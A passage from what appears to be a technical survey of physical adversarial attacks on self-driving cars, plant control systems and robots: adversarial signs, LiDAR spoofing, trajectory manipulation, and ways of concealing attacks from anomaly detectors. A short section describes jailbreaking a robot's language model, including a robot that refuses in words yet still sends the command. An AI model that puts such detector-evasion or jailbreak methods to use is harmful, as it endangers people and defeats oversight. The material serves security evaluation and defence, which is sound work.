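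The theorem also does not show that a model resistant to small pixel changes is safe from real attacks. It rules out those attacks only if the feature-space limits include every change that real objects can produce, and a bag over a stop sign changes thousands of pixels by a large amount.

### Angle, distance and light

A car sees a roadside object from many positions as it approaches. Early adversarial pictures often lost their effect after a slight change of viewpoint or lighting, which suggested that moving machines might be safe from them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included such changes in the search itself, a method they call expectation over transformation:

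maximise E[log P(target label | t(x′))] subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

The original design is x and the altered one is x′. Each t is one possible camera view of the object, for example with the object rotated by 20 degrees in dim light. P is the probability the model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, and d measures how different the two designs look. E is the average over all the views, so the attacker looks for one design that works well on average.

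Athalye and colleagues printed a plastic turtle coloured to make an image classifier label it a rifle, and a baseball coloured to be labelled an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, something else incorrect in 16, and a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, something else incorrect in 31, and a baseball in 10. It labelled ordinary copies of both objects correctly every time.

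An attack that succeeds in 82 per cent of photographs will not necessarily succeed in 82 per cent of encounters. If errors in successive pictures were independent, the classifier would make the intended mistake in ten pictures in a row only 14 per cent of the time (0.82¹⁰). But successive pictures from a moving car look alike, so errors probably come in runs and the true figure could be much higher. Measuring it requires a test with a moving camera.

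An attack that must work under more conditions generally needs a more visible change. In simulations by Athalye and colleagues, the average change per pixel was about 100 times as large for solid objects as for flat pictures, yet the success rate was lower, at 83 per cent compared with 96. They also had full access to the classifier, which a roadside attacker may not have.

### Sensors and transmitters

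A false sensor reading ỹ has to lie within the range that the device can report:

y_min ≤ ỹ ≤ y_max

Huang and colleagues applied this limit in their reactor simulations.

Attackers who send radio signals or light also depend on their transmitter. In open space, a transmitter that radiates power P equally in all directions produces a signal of strength

S = P / (4πd²)

at distance d, so reaching twice as far requires four times the power. A directional transmitter reaches further but has to follow a moving target.

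An attacker's range also limits how long an attack can last. If a roadside jammer works up to 50 metres away, a car passing at 50 kilometres per hour is within range for at most about seven seconds. The jammer cannot endanger a car that can drive safely for eight seconds without the jammed signal. The limits that De Persis and Tesi place on the number and total duration of interruptions can represent such an attacker.

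### Vehicles that obey physics and traffic law

An attacker can also use unusual driving to cause a wrong prediction in an automated car, which predicts where nearby vehicles will go from how they have moved in the last few seconds. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied an attacker who drives one car near the target. In their example, the attacker stays in lane but moves slightly from side to side. The target predicts a lane change and brakes to make room, which could cause a rear-end collision on a highway.

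Zhang and colleagues kept the attacking car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the average in recorded traffic. They also kept the car within one metre of its original path, which is how far a car about 1.7 metres wide can move from the middle of a lane about 3.7 metres wide before it crosses the line. Within these limits, the attack raised the prediction error by about 150 per cent and moved the predicted path by more than half a lane in 62 per cent of cases.

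Separate limits on each quantity do not guarantee that a real car could follow the path, because a car's position depends on its earlier speed and steering. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, therefore let the attacker change only the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which describes how sharply the car turns. They then calculate the speed v, heading θ and position (x, y) one time step Δt after another:

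v(t+1) = v(t) + a(t)Δt

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)κ(t)Δt

x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1) cos θ(t+1) Δt

y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t+1) sin θ(t+1) Δt

The attacker may change the acceleration by at most 2 metres per second squared and the curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. The curvature itself may not exceed 0.2 per metre, which corresponds to a turn with a radius of 5 metres.

A path that a car can drive may still be illegal or look strange. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, handle this with penalties. Their search minimises

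attack loss + α × collision penalty + β × distance from the normal path + γ × penalty for impossible motion

where α, β and γ set the weight of each penalty. The collision penalty stands in for traffic rules in general, so they also asked people to judge the results. The judges considered 4.4 per cent of the attack paths to break a rule. Wan and colleagues, whose tool is called PlanFuzz, made obeying the traffic rules a firm requirement for any vehicle the attacker adds. Real attackers can break the law, but a car hit by somebody who ran a red light has revealed little about its own software.

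### Sensors that have to agree

In a plant, physical laws link one sensor to another. For a water tank,

floor area × rate of change of level = inflow − outflow

If the flow meters show a net inflow of 10 litres a minute into a tank with a floor area of one square metre, the level must rise by one centimetre a minute. An attacker who freezes the level reading but leaves the flow readings alone creates a contradiction that a detector can find.

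Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested how well an attacker could hide from such a detector. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input, trained here on normal readings from a water system. The network reproduces familiar combinations of readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the average squared error over n readings exceeds a threshold:

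(1/n) Σ (reading_i − reproduced reading_i)² > threshold

Erba and colleagues assumed that the attacker could falsify readings from only some of the sensors and had to produce each false reading before the next one was due. An attacker without a copy of the detector could not test readings on the real one, because a failed test might raise the alarm.

They compared three ways of hiding an attack already in progress. In a replay, the attacker sends old readings from a normal period. An attacker with a copy of the detector can adjust readings until the copy no longer flags them as abnormal. Without a copy, the attacker can train another neural network on normal readings and use it to make abnormal ones look normal. The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attack periods that it detects.

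| Sensors under the attacker's control | System | No hiding | Replay | With a copy of the detector | Without a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Simulated network, 43 sensors | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All | Real test plant, 82 sensors | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Those on one controller | Simulated network | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Those on one controller | Real test plant | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

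For an attacker who can manipulate every sensor, replaying old readings is the easiest method and works at least as well as the others. When the attacker had only one controller on the test plant, replay hid almost nothing because the old readings contradicted live ones from the rest of the plant. An attacker with a copy of the detector could reduce its recall to 0.12 by changing the readings of only 4 of the 82 sensors.

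Erba and colleagues conclude that a replay makes detection more likely whenever the attacker controls less than 95 per cent of the sensors. This is consistent with one series of tests on the simulated network, where replays helped the attacker only once they controlled about 40 of the 43 sensors. But in the table, a replay through one controller lowers recall in both systems, which does not fit the conclusion.

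All the methods met the time limit. Readings at the test plant arrived every second, and the adjustments took 0.6 seconds on average with a copy of the detector and 5 milliseconds without one. In a live trial at the plant, where the attacker could change every sensor, the detector detected four of five unhidden manipulations and none of the hidden ones.

### Below the alarm threshold

Many plants use a simpler detector, which compares each measurement with the value that a model of the plant predicts. The difference is the residual r. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, call an attack stealthy if at every step k

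‖r_k‖ < δ_r + δ_α

The term δ_r allows for the residual in normal operation, and δ_α is an extra margin that keeps false alarms rare.

This limit makes it possible to calculate the worst hidden attack. Suppose the attacker adds a constant false offset a to some signals. Once the plant settles, the offset has moved its state by G_x a and the residual by G_r a, where the matrices G_x and G_r describe the plant and the detector. The attacker's problem is then to

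maximise ‖G_x a‖ subject to ‖G_r a‖ ≤ δ_α

Doubling the margin doubles how far an attacker can move the plant without being detected, so an operator who raises the threshold to avoid false alarms also lets the attacker move it farther. The attacker has to increase the offset slowly, because a sudden jump could exceed the threshold before the plant settles.

An attacker needs resources to stay hidden, and Teixeira and colleagues classify attacks along three dimensions. System knowledge is what the attacker knows in advance about the plant, its controller and its detector. Disclosure resources are the signals the attacker can read during the attack, and disruption resources are the signals or equipment the attacker can change or block.

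They tried four attacks on a laboratory process with four connected water tanks, two pumps and two sensors on a wireless network. The state was unsafe if a tank emptied or overflowed.

| Attack | System knowledge | Disclosure | Disruption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks 90% of messages from both sensors | Levels hardly change; no alarm |
| Replay | None for the replay itself | Records one sensor | Replaces that sensor's readings and opens a tap | Tank 4 empties; no alarm |
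| Zero dynamics | Exact model of the plant | None | Falsifies commands to both pumps | Tank 3 empties after about 25 seconds; alarm follows |
| Bias injection | How the plant and detector settle under a constant offset | None | Falsifies one pump command and one sensor | Tank 4 overflows after about 155 seconds; no alarm |

Denial of service needs the fewest resources. It did the least harm because the process, like the chemical reactor, was steady. Missing messages are easy to notice, but operators may blame them on a poor network.

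In a zero-dynamics attack, false commands change the tank levels in a way that cancels out at the sensors. The attacker needs an exact model and a plant in which such hidden changes grow. Once tank 3 was empty and a pump had reached its limit, the model no longer matched the process and the residual rose sharply, but the damage had already been done.

Bias injection also produced an unsafe state, but it required less knowledge and triggered no alarm. A threat model that includes only attackers with complete knowledge would not show how little knowledge bias injection needs. The replay attack required someone to open a tap and enough knowledge of the pipes to predict which sensor would react.

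### Cost and number of attempts

An attacker with a budget C can make N attempts only if their total cost stays within it:

c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N ≤ C

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose an altered sign fools 5 per cent of passing cars. An attacker who wants to harm any car has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding by the time 60 have passed. The chance is only 5 per cent if the attacker wants to harm one particular car that passes the sign once.

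An attacker can test far more candidate paths on a computer than on a road. One of Zhang and colleagues' search methods needs only the prediction model's outputs, and its settings allow 10 candidate paths in each of 100 rounds. Running these roughly 1,000 trials is easy with a copy of the model but impractical if each one means driving past the target car. An attacker without a copy may be able to use a similar model instead. Cao and colleagues found transfer rates of at least 77 per cent between versions of a prediction model that shared the same basic network.

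Difficulty also matters when an attacker chooses between methods. Gilmer and colleagues note that subtly altering a stop sign takes expertise and may not work on a real car. Protecting the car against this attack therefore adds little security while anyone can knock the sign over.

### Limits that are too loose or too tight

Schumann and colleagues show how much of an attack's apparent danger can come from physically impossible driving. They used 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator and had a model predict the turning car's position over the next 1.2 seconds. Each attack in the table was designed to maximize the average prediction error.

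| What the attacker may change | Average error (metres) | Attacker's average acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 | 0.5 |
| Past positions | 4.045 | 53.4 |
| Past positions, with limits from traffic data | 3.073 | 49.4 |
| Past acceleration and steering | 1.030 | 1.7 |
| Acceleration and steering, with the future path kept close to the original turn | 0.250 | 0.9 |

The paths included an acceleration of 53 metres per second squared, more than five times that of gravity, and turns with an average radius of less than 5 centimetres. Excluding such driving reduced the error by three quarters.

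The last row addresses a less obvious problem, which arises when the attacker changes only the past path. The car may end up where it can no longer make the turn, so a prediction that it will not turn may be correct even though the calculation counts it as a large error.

The figure of 0.250 metres is probably too low, though. When Schumann and colleagues ran the search under the same limits but aimed it at the error in the final position, the average error was 0.581 metres. A search aimed directly at the average error should have found at least that much, so the search that produced 0.250 metres missed the worst case. A low error is reassuring only if it results from realistic limits on the attacker rather than from a weak search.

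The results of Cao and colleagues illustrate both mistakes. Their recordings gave each car's position only twice a second, and accelerations calculated from these data exceeded 20 metres per second squared, about twice what a top sports car can manage. They repeated Zhang and colleagues' search with the original limits and with realistic ones, then tried a better search. Without an attack, the average error of one prediction model was 1.83 metres. The original search raised it to 2.34 metres under the original limits, but 10 per cent of the paths turned too sharply for a real car. Under realistic limits, the same search raised the error to only 1.88 metres, which would suggest that the attack was harmless when restricted to plausible driving. The better search raised it to 3.39 metres under the realistic limits.

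Part of that last increase came from letting the attack change where the attacker's car was when the target made its prediction. A version that could not change that position reached 2.23 metres, still well above 1.88.

Assumptions about the defender can exaggerate risk too. In 150 simulated scenes, a car that followed a six-second plan without updating it had 26 collisions under attack, while a car that used the same planner but replanned every half second had 12. In both cases the other vehicles replayed recorded movements, so they could not brake or swerve to avoid a collision.

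Limits that are too loose can also lead to poor defences. Cao and colleagues trained prediction models on attack paths to make the models more robust, and unrealistic paths gave much worse protection than realistic ones. Other limits are so tight that they exclude attacks people can easily carry out. The pixel rule, for example, excludes putting a bag over the stop sign.

### A threat model for the narrow road

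The car on the narrow road needs three threat models, one for each outcome. In all of them, the attacker is one person on foot who has an hour at the roadside before the car arrives and can use only objects they can carry. The attacker can't access the car's interior, network connection or map, or the company's servers.

The lane is 2.7 metres wide, and the car is 2.11 metres wide and travelling at 30 kilometres per hour. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 5.8 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within 14.2 metres, or 1.7 seconds. If it normally takes half a second to respond, that leaves 1.2 seconds of slack.

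| | Collision caused by false data | Needless stop | Braking too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The car hits a pedestrian for whom it would otherwise have stopped | The car stays still for at least a minute on a passable road | Extra computation delays the brake command by more than 1.2 seconds |
| Knowledge | A copy of the detector, but not the pedestrian's clothing or exact path | The planner's rules, from its source code or from watching similar cars | A copy of the perception software and the type of computer that runs it |
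| Access | The verge, and so part of the camera's view | The verge | The verge, and so part of the camera's view |
| Permitted actions | Put printed covers on the boxes | Move the boxes or add more, outside the lane | Put printed covers on the boxes |
| Forbidden actions | Hiding the pedestrian, dazzling the camera, touching the car | Putting anything in the lane or changing its markings | Hiding the pedestrian, dazzling the camera, touching the car |
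| Conditions to survive | The whole approach, in daylight and at dusk | Small differences in the car's position | The whole approach, on the car's own computer |
| Attempts | One pass, with no rehearsal on the target car | Ten passing cars | One pass, with no rehearsal on the target car |
| Evidence of success | The car stops for a dummy beside plain boxes but hits it beside the covered ones; its log shows the dummy missing or in the wrong place | Human drivers pass the boxes, and the car passes once they are gone | The car stops for a dummy beside plain boxes but hits it beside the covered ones; its log shows a correct detection that came too late |

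The rule against hiding the pedestrian has the same purpose as the rule against walls. If the boxes blocked the view, no detector could find the pedestrian, and the test would show only a real but different flaw, that the car was going too fast past a blind spot.

The two collision models permit the same actions and involve the same injury, so a tester needs the car's log to determine whether the attacker violated integrity or availability. The covers might do both, by delaying the software and making it misjudge the pedestrian's position. The tester would then have to correct one fault at a time in simulation to find out which was enough to cause the collision.

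The comparison with human drivers matters most for the needless stop, because the car has just under 30 centimetres to spare on each side of the lane. If most people also refuse to drive between the boxes, the narrow gap explains the stop, and the attacker has not found a flaw in the planner.

The late-braking model depends heavily on speed. At 20 kilometres per hour, the same calculation gives a slack of about 2.6 seconds, so an attack that adds two seconds of delay would not make the car hit the pedestrian, although it would at 30 kilometres per hour.

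## Attacks that cause unsafe behaviour

Hiding the pedestrian on the narrow road in a single camera picture would probably have no effect on the car. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour, the car can delay braking by 1.2 seconds and still stop in time. The attack has to hide the pedestrian for all of that time, until the car is 10 metres away, which is about 24 pictures in a row if the camera takes 20 a second.

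In general, a car travelling at speed v, which responds after time t and brakes at rate a, cannot avoid an obstacle first detected at distance d if

d < vt + v²/(2a).

The harm also varies in degree. If the car detects the pedestrian at 8 metres instead of 10, it hits them at about 17 kilometres per hour.

### Four levels of success

A detector's error affects braking only if it persists through tracking and planning, so researchers can measure an attack's success at any of these four levels.

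| Level | An attack that hides an object succeeds if | What can still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The detector misses the object in one picture | The tracker remembers the object from earlier pictures |
| Track | The tracker drops the object or never starts following it | Another sensor or the map shows it |
| Trajectory | The car takes an unsafe path or crosses a stop line | The car detects the object with enough distance left, or nobody is in the way |
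| Collision | The car hits somebody or something | Nothing |

The later stages can enlarge an error or filter it out. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo et al., 2025) surveyed 121 papers and traced how errors spread from sensors to physical effects. Tracking and prediction can turn a small error in an object's position into a false forecast that it will cut in front of the car. But Apollo, an open-source driving system, smooths each object's recorded path and may not predict the movement of slow objects at all. An attack that works on a prediction model in isolation may therefore have no effect on a car that uses Apollo.

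Even collision counts need to be compared with those from normal traffic. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) simulated connected vehicles that act on one another's messages. A run combining all the attacks had as many collisions as a run without attacks, but seven of its collisions were linked to attacked messages in the logs. The attacks had changed which vehicles crashed without changing the total.

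### Hiding a sign in 91 per cent of pictures

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 48 kilometres per hour (30 miles per hour). Its camera takes 20 pictures a second and can see the sign from 45 metres. The car holds its speed until it is 15 metres from the sign, when it has to start braking. That leaves about 45 pictures in which to detect the sign. The tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after 40 misses in a row.

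| Pictures in which the detector sees the sign | Share of pictures in which the sign is hidden | What the tracker does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 to 45 | 91% | Starts a track at picture 45 | The car stops, just in time |
| 1 to 4 | 91% | Drops the track at picture 44 | The car crosses the line |
| 1 to 4, and 25 | 89% | Keeps the track throughout | The car stops |

The first two attacks have the same success rate per picture but opposite results, because the outcome depends on the order of successes and failures as well as the total number of successes. The same is true of lost signals in a control loop.

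An attack's effect also depends on whether the car is already tracking the sign. If the attack fails at random in one picture in ten, the detector will hardly ever see the sign in four pictures in a row, so a track will rarely start. But if a track already exists, the chance that the detector misses the sign in all of the next 40 pictures is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. Even with a 98 per cent success rate, that chance is only about 45 per cent.

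### Stop signs and pedestrians

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car break the law. They printed altered signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors recognised them. They then used these detection rates in a simulated car with a tracker, planner and brakes, and ran it ten times at each of three speeds from 40 to 56 kilometres per hour.

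The strongest attack hid the sign in 71.2 per cent of pictures, averaged over nine distance ranges. No attack made the car cross the line at speeds where it reliably stopped for an ordinary sign. The attacks worked best far from the sign, where the car did not yet need to brake. One attack left the sign visible in 90.4 per cent of pictures between 15 and 20 metres, just before the point where a car travelling at 48 kilometres per hour needs to brake.

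The attack also accounts for little of the 71.2 per cent figure. The detector in that test, YOLO v2, never recognised even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres. By the same measure, it missed the unaltered sign in 66.4 per cent of pictures, so the attack added less than five percentage points.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances between the point where the detector first picks up the sign and the point where the car must brake. Violations rose from zero to about 70 per cent on average, and to 100 per cent for one detector at 56 kilometres per hour. The original attack had hidden the sign in 12 per cent of pictures at distances of 20 to 25 metres, and the new one hid it in 93 per cent.

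They also tested a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer. The original pattern led to collisions in about 47 per cent of simulated runs, and the redesigned one in about 82 per cent. With the original pattern, the collision rate rose from 7 per cent at 40 kilometres per hour to 80 per cent at 56. Their finding that earlier attacks had no effect on driving therefore applies only to stop signs.

The simulation treated each detection within a range of distances as an independent random event, but real misses tend to come in runs. Because the tracker responds to runs, the violation rates could be too high or too low.

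Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, reached a similar result with a partly overlapping team. They simulated three stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, light and weather. Two never caused a violation, and the third caused one only at 16 kilometres per hour, the lowest speed. A slow car spends longer near the altered sign, which gives the tracker time to drop it. Because a fast car has to brake from farther away, where signs are easier to hide, results at one speed are weak evidence about another.

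### Production cars

Carmakers do not publish their sign-recognition software, so an attacker usually has to design an altered sign using a public detector and hope it also works on the car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested this approach on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They ran three trials of each of the 30 combinations of three published attacks, two public detectors and the cars' five sign functions (two for stop signs and three for speed limits).

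Only two of the 30 combinations succeeded, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. They worked every time and the rest never did, for an overall success rate of 6.7 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks on unfamiliar detectors. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), had consistently fooled one commercial system, but the newer results show that success against one model is little evidence of success against others.

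The researchers drove at 8 kilometres per hour on a car park roof in bright sun. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, so the test did not show whether any car would have driven through a junction.

One reason for the failures may be that the cars remember signs by location. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still remembered it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a false sign has to work only once. If the approach has m such moments and the attack succeeds at moment i with probability f_i, then

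chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

chance of adding a sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

With five moments and a 50 per cent chance of success at each (f = 0.5), hiding succeeds 3 per cent of the time and adding 97 per cent. For equal values of f, hiding is never more likely to succeed than adding, because hiding must work at every moment while adding needs to work at only one.

Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. Differences between the public detectors and the carmakers' own software probably mattered too.

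### One kind of access, either goal

A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses and measures how long the reflections take to return. Each reflection becomes a point in a three-dimensional picture. An attacker with a laser can add false reflections, a technique called spoofing.

Early attempts to create a false obstacle replayed recorded laser signals, and *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that none fooled Apollo. A real vehicle seven metres ahead produced far more points, over a wider angle, than the spoofer could. Later attackers designed the false points to exploit weaknesses in the detector.

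*Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2021) assumed an attacker who could add up to 200 false points within an angle of 10 degrees, and used them to hide a real object. The false reflections made parts of the object seem farther away, so the detector no longer found a complete car or pedestrian. *You Can't See Me* (2022) also hid objects, by creating strong false reflections so close to the sensor that it automatically discarded them and lost the real reflections as well. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reported that a mirror can both add and remove objects.

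An attacker can choose at the time of the attack whether to cause a needless stop or a collision, so you can't predict which to expect from a threat model that lists only the attacker's equipment.

Newer lidar sensors resist attacks that add false objects better than attacks that hide real ones. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine models from two generations. Newer models vary the timing of their pulses or mark them with a pattern, which makes it hard to place false points precisely. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reports that these features largely deterred false objects, but that attacks which hide objects worked on both generations. An attacker can hide an object without precise timing by flooding the sensor with pulses until its picture is close to random noise. According to *Neural Reconstruction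 of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), existing countermeasures do not reliably prevent missed pedestrians.

Moving vehicles are harder to test safely. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tried to hide objects from a real driving system, but kept the vehicle to 5 kilometres per hour to avoid damaging the test site. At that speed a car can stop within about a metre, far less than it would need on a motorway.

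The choice between the two goals also arises when cars share what their sensors detect. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one of the cars and has valid credentials, so authentication does not stop the attack. The attacker shifts the apparent position of another vehicle by at most half a metre per frame. Shifting it towards the victim's lane makes the vehicle seem about to cut in, and shifting it away hides a real cut-in.

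Each shift was small, but the tracker accumulated an error of about 1.4 metres, which the prediction model increased to 3 to 5 metres. In simulation, the false cut-in caused needless braking in 9 of 12 cases, and the concealed cut-in raised the risk of collision in 4 of 10. With so few cases, the difference between these rates could easily be due to chance. Existing defences detected fewer than 13 per cent of these gradual attacks. A new defence, which compares the cars' data about individual nearby vehicles, detected 58 to 84 per cent in simulated traffic, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

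### Robots that follow pictures and instructions

Vision-language-action models, such as the one that moved the Lego brick, have no separate tracker or planner, so a mistake can reach the motors in one step. The model may correct the mistake when the next image arrives.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) placed specially designed objects in view of such robots and made them fail to grasp things, in simulation and on real machines. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used natural-looking printed patches to steer robots towards movements the attacker chose. One version of their attack needs access only to the actions the model outputs, not to its inner workings.

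A failed grasp usually means only that the robot has not done its job, although *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) points out that mishandling an object can damage property. A movement chosen by the attacker could hit someone. Both lower the robot's success rate, so a tester cannot distinguish them by that rate alone. To measure danger, the tester would also have to record the arm's speed and force and its distance from people.

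An attacker can also try to persuade a robot to do harm by jailbreaking it, which means getting its language model to ignore its restrictions. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) cites *BadRobot*, a 2025 paper that applies jailbreaking to robots. The robot may recognise people and objects correctly but still carry out an instruction it should have refused, which fits NIST's category of misuse.

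An attack can again succeed to different degrees. The model may agree to a harmful request but output a movement that the arm can't make. It may also refuse in its reply and still send the command, so a tester has to check both. Speed and force limits set outside the model offer some protection in every case, because no prompt can change them.

### How published attacks divide

Shen and colleagues classified the goals of 54 attacks on automated driving, published between 2017 and early 2022. They counted 96.3 per cent as attacks on integrity, 3.7 per cent as attacks on confidentiality, and none as attacks on availability.

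The count of zero depends partly on their definition, which classifies attacks by the property violated in a component's output. A false obstacle that leaves a car stuck in the road therefore counts as an integrity attack. They name four papers whose attacks aim to leave a car stuck. For comparison, they cite a survey of drone security in which 8 of 19 attacks were on availability. They give the share as 88.9 per cent, but 8 of 19 is 42 per cent, so one of the figures must be wrong.

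Zhang, Luo and colleagues searched for work published from 2015 to 2025, grouped the attacks by sensor and technique, and traced each type to its physical effects. Of the 34 types in their main table, four end only in braking, and at least seven more can end in braking or in something else, such as a collision. Most of the others end in a collision, a broken traffic rule or a car that leaves its lane or the road. Two types work by delaying perception, and both end in a collision, so availability attacks can also cause unsafe behaviour.

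These counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not necessarily what works on the road. Shen and colleagues found that only 16 of 63 attack and defence evaluations tested the effect on driving. Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation had been tested on a system that combines several sensors.

### Whether stops are easier to cause

Researchers often assume that making a car stop is easier than making it crash. The table compares the most direct method for each.

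| Demand on the attacker | Collision, by hiding a real object | Needless stop, by adding a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Somebody or something must be in the car's path during the attack | The road can be empty |
| Persistence | Almost every picture until it is too late to brake | Long enough to start a track, and longer to keep the car waiting |
| Precision | Crude interference may be enough | The false object must look real and lie close to the car's path |
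| Other sensors | Every sensor that could detect the object, if any one of them can trigger braking | Only one, under the same rule |

Zhang, Luo and colleagues generally rate hiding an object as more demanding in timing and persistence than creating a false one, because hiding needs an error in every frame, while a false object can survive some gaps. Creating a false object requires more precision, because nearby objects produce dense, detailed data that are hard to fake. The group considers it difficult to spoof an object within five metres of a modern LiDAR, though a false vehicle farther away may still cause braking if the car predicts that it will cut in.

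The last row depends on how the designer combines the sensors. If either the camera or the LiDAR can trigger braking, the arrangement resembles one-out-of-two voting in a plant's safety system. One false detection stops the car, but an attacker who wants a collision has to fool both sensors. If both sensors must detect an obstacle before the car brakes, one missed detection is enough for a collision, and a false obstacle stops the car only if it appears in both. Requiring agreement therefore makes needless stops rarer but collisions easier to cause.

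The assumption therefore holds for a car that brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, and for one that keeps a record of every stop sign it has detected. It fails for newer LiDARs on their own, because hiding an object from them is now easier than adding one. If the car detects that its LiDAR is producing noise and pulls over, an attacker who wanted a collision causes a needless stop instead.

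## Making a vehicle or robot stop without need

A spoofed LiDAR reflection can make a car brake for an object that is not there. Wan and colleagues described a different problem, semantic denial of service, in which an overcautious decision makes a working vehicle fail at its task. For example, Apollo's planner treats the empty lane between cardboard boxes beside a narrow road as blocked, even though the car's sensors can locate the boxes correctly. The term covers emergency stops, permanent stops, and cases where the car keeps moving but gives up a turn or lane change that its route requires.

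The software keeps running and each stage delivers its output on time, so a watchdog program that restarts frozen software does not act. Gu and colleagues distinguish "denial of action" from latency attacks because it adds no computation. Limiting the computation that each input can cause may help against late answers, but it has no effect on denial of action.

### Why cautious design invites it

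Wan and colleagues expected these flaws to be common because a single fatal crash can ruin a company's reputation or end its business, while a needless stop usually costs a few minutes. A simple calculation shows how this helps an attacker. Suppose a planner estimates the probability p that driving on will cause a collision. If a collision costs C and a needless stop costs S, stopping is the cheaper choice when

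pC > (1 − p)S, or p > S / (S + C).

If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever p, its estimated probability that an obstacle is in the way, exceeds about 0.1 per cent. An attacker only has to raise p from almost zero to just above that threshold to cause a needless stop, but has to push p below it while a real obstacle is in the way to cause a collision. Apollo's planner mostly compares distances instead of probabilities, but a wide safety margin has the same effect.

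The calculation also treats S as a small, fixed cost, although an attacker can choose a place where a stop costs far more.

Cautious self-driving cars have got stuck even without an attack. Wan and colleagues cite a video in which traffic cones that did not block the road held up a Waymo car for more than ten minutes. The car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner was at fault, although Waymo published no explanation. The car called remote staff twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. Waymo's cars also had difficulty pulling away from stop signs because human drivers took advantage of their caution.

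### A testable rule for needless stops

PlanFuzz, the tool that Wan and colleagues built, looks for violations of one property:

safe to drive → do not stop.

A tester can recognise a collision automatically, but no simple measurement shows that a stop was needless. PlanFuzz therefore replaces "safe to drive" with rules that a computer can check, called planning invariants. Each invariant names a driving situation, sets constraints on the objects in the scene, and states what the car should do if every object meets them. The constraints follow driving norms such as those in drivers' handbooks:

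- A static object must lie wholly outside the lanes the car plans to use. In a lane of width w, this means that every corner of the object is more than w/2 from the lane's centre line.
- Another vehicle must either follow the car at a safe distance without going faster, or keep to a lane the car does not need.
- A pedestrian must stay off the road and, if walking, must not be heading towards the car's lane.

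If all the objects comply and the planner still gives up the manoeuvre, PlanFuzz has found a flaw. The eight invariants cover following a lane on single-lane and multi-lane roads, changing lane, passing an obstruction by using the oncoming lane, crossing three kinds of junction, and parking.

The attacker can add only what the constraints allow, and a competent driver would normally carry on under those conditions, so a violation is strong evidence of a flaw. Some of the norms are still debatable. A person standing beside a crossing may be about to step out, and many careful drivers would wait for a few seconds. The fault in that case is less that the vehicle stops than that it never starts again, but the invariant does not distinguish between the two.

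### How the search works

PlanFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that runs another program on many altered inputs in search of failures. It works in five steps:

1. The tester records the planner's inputs during normal drives. Wan and colleagues recorded 40 drives in a simulator, which gave 28,789 starting scenes according to their evaluation (their introduction gives 11,912).
2. The tester marks the places in the source code where the planner decides to stop. PlanFuzz traces the code backwards from there to find every comparison that can affect the decision.
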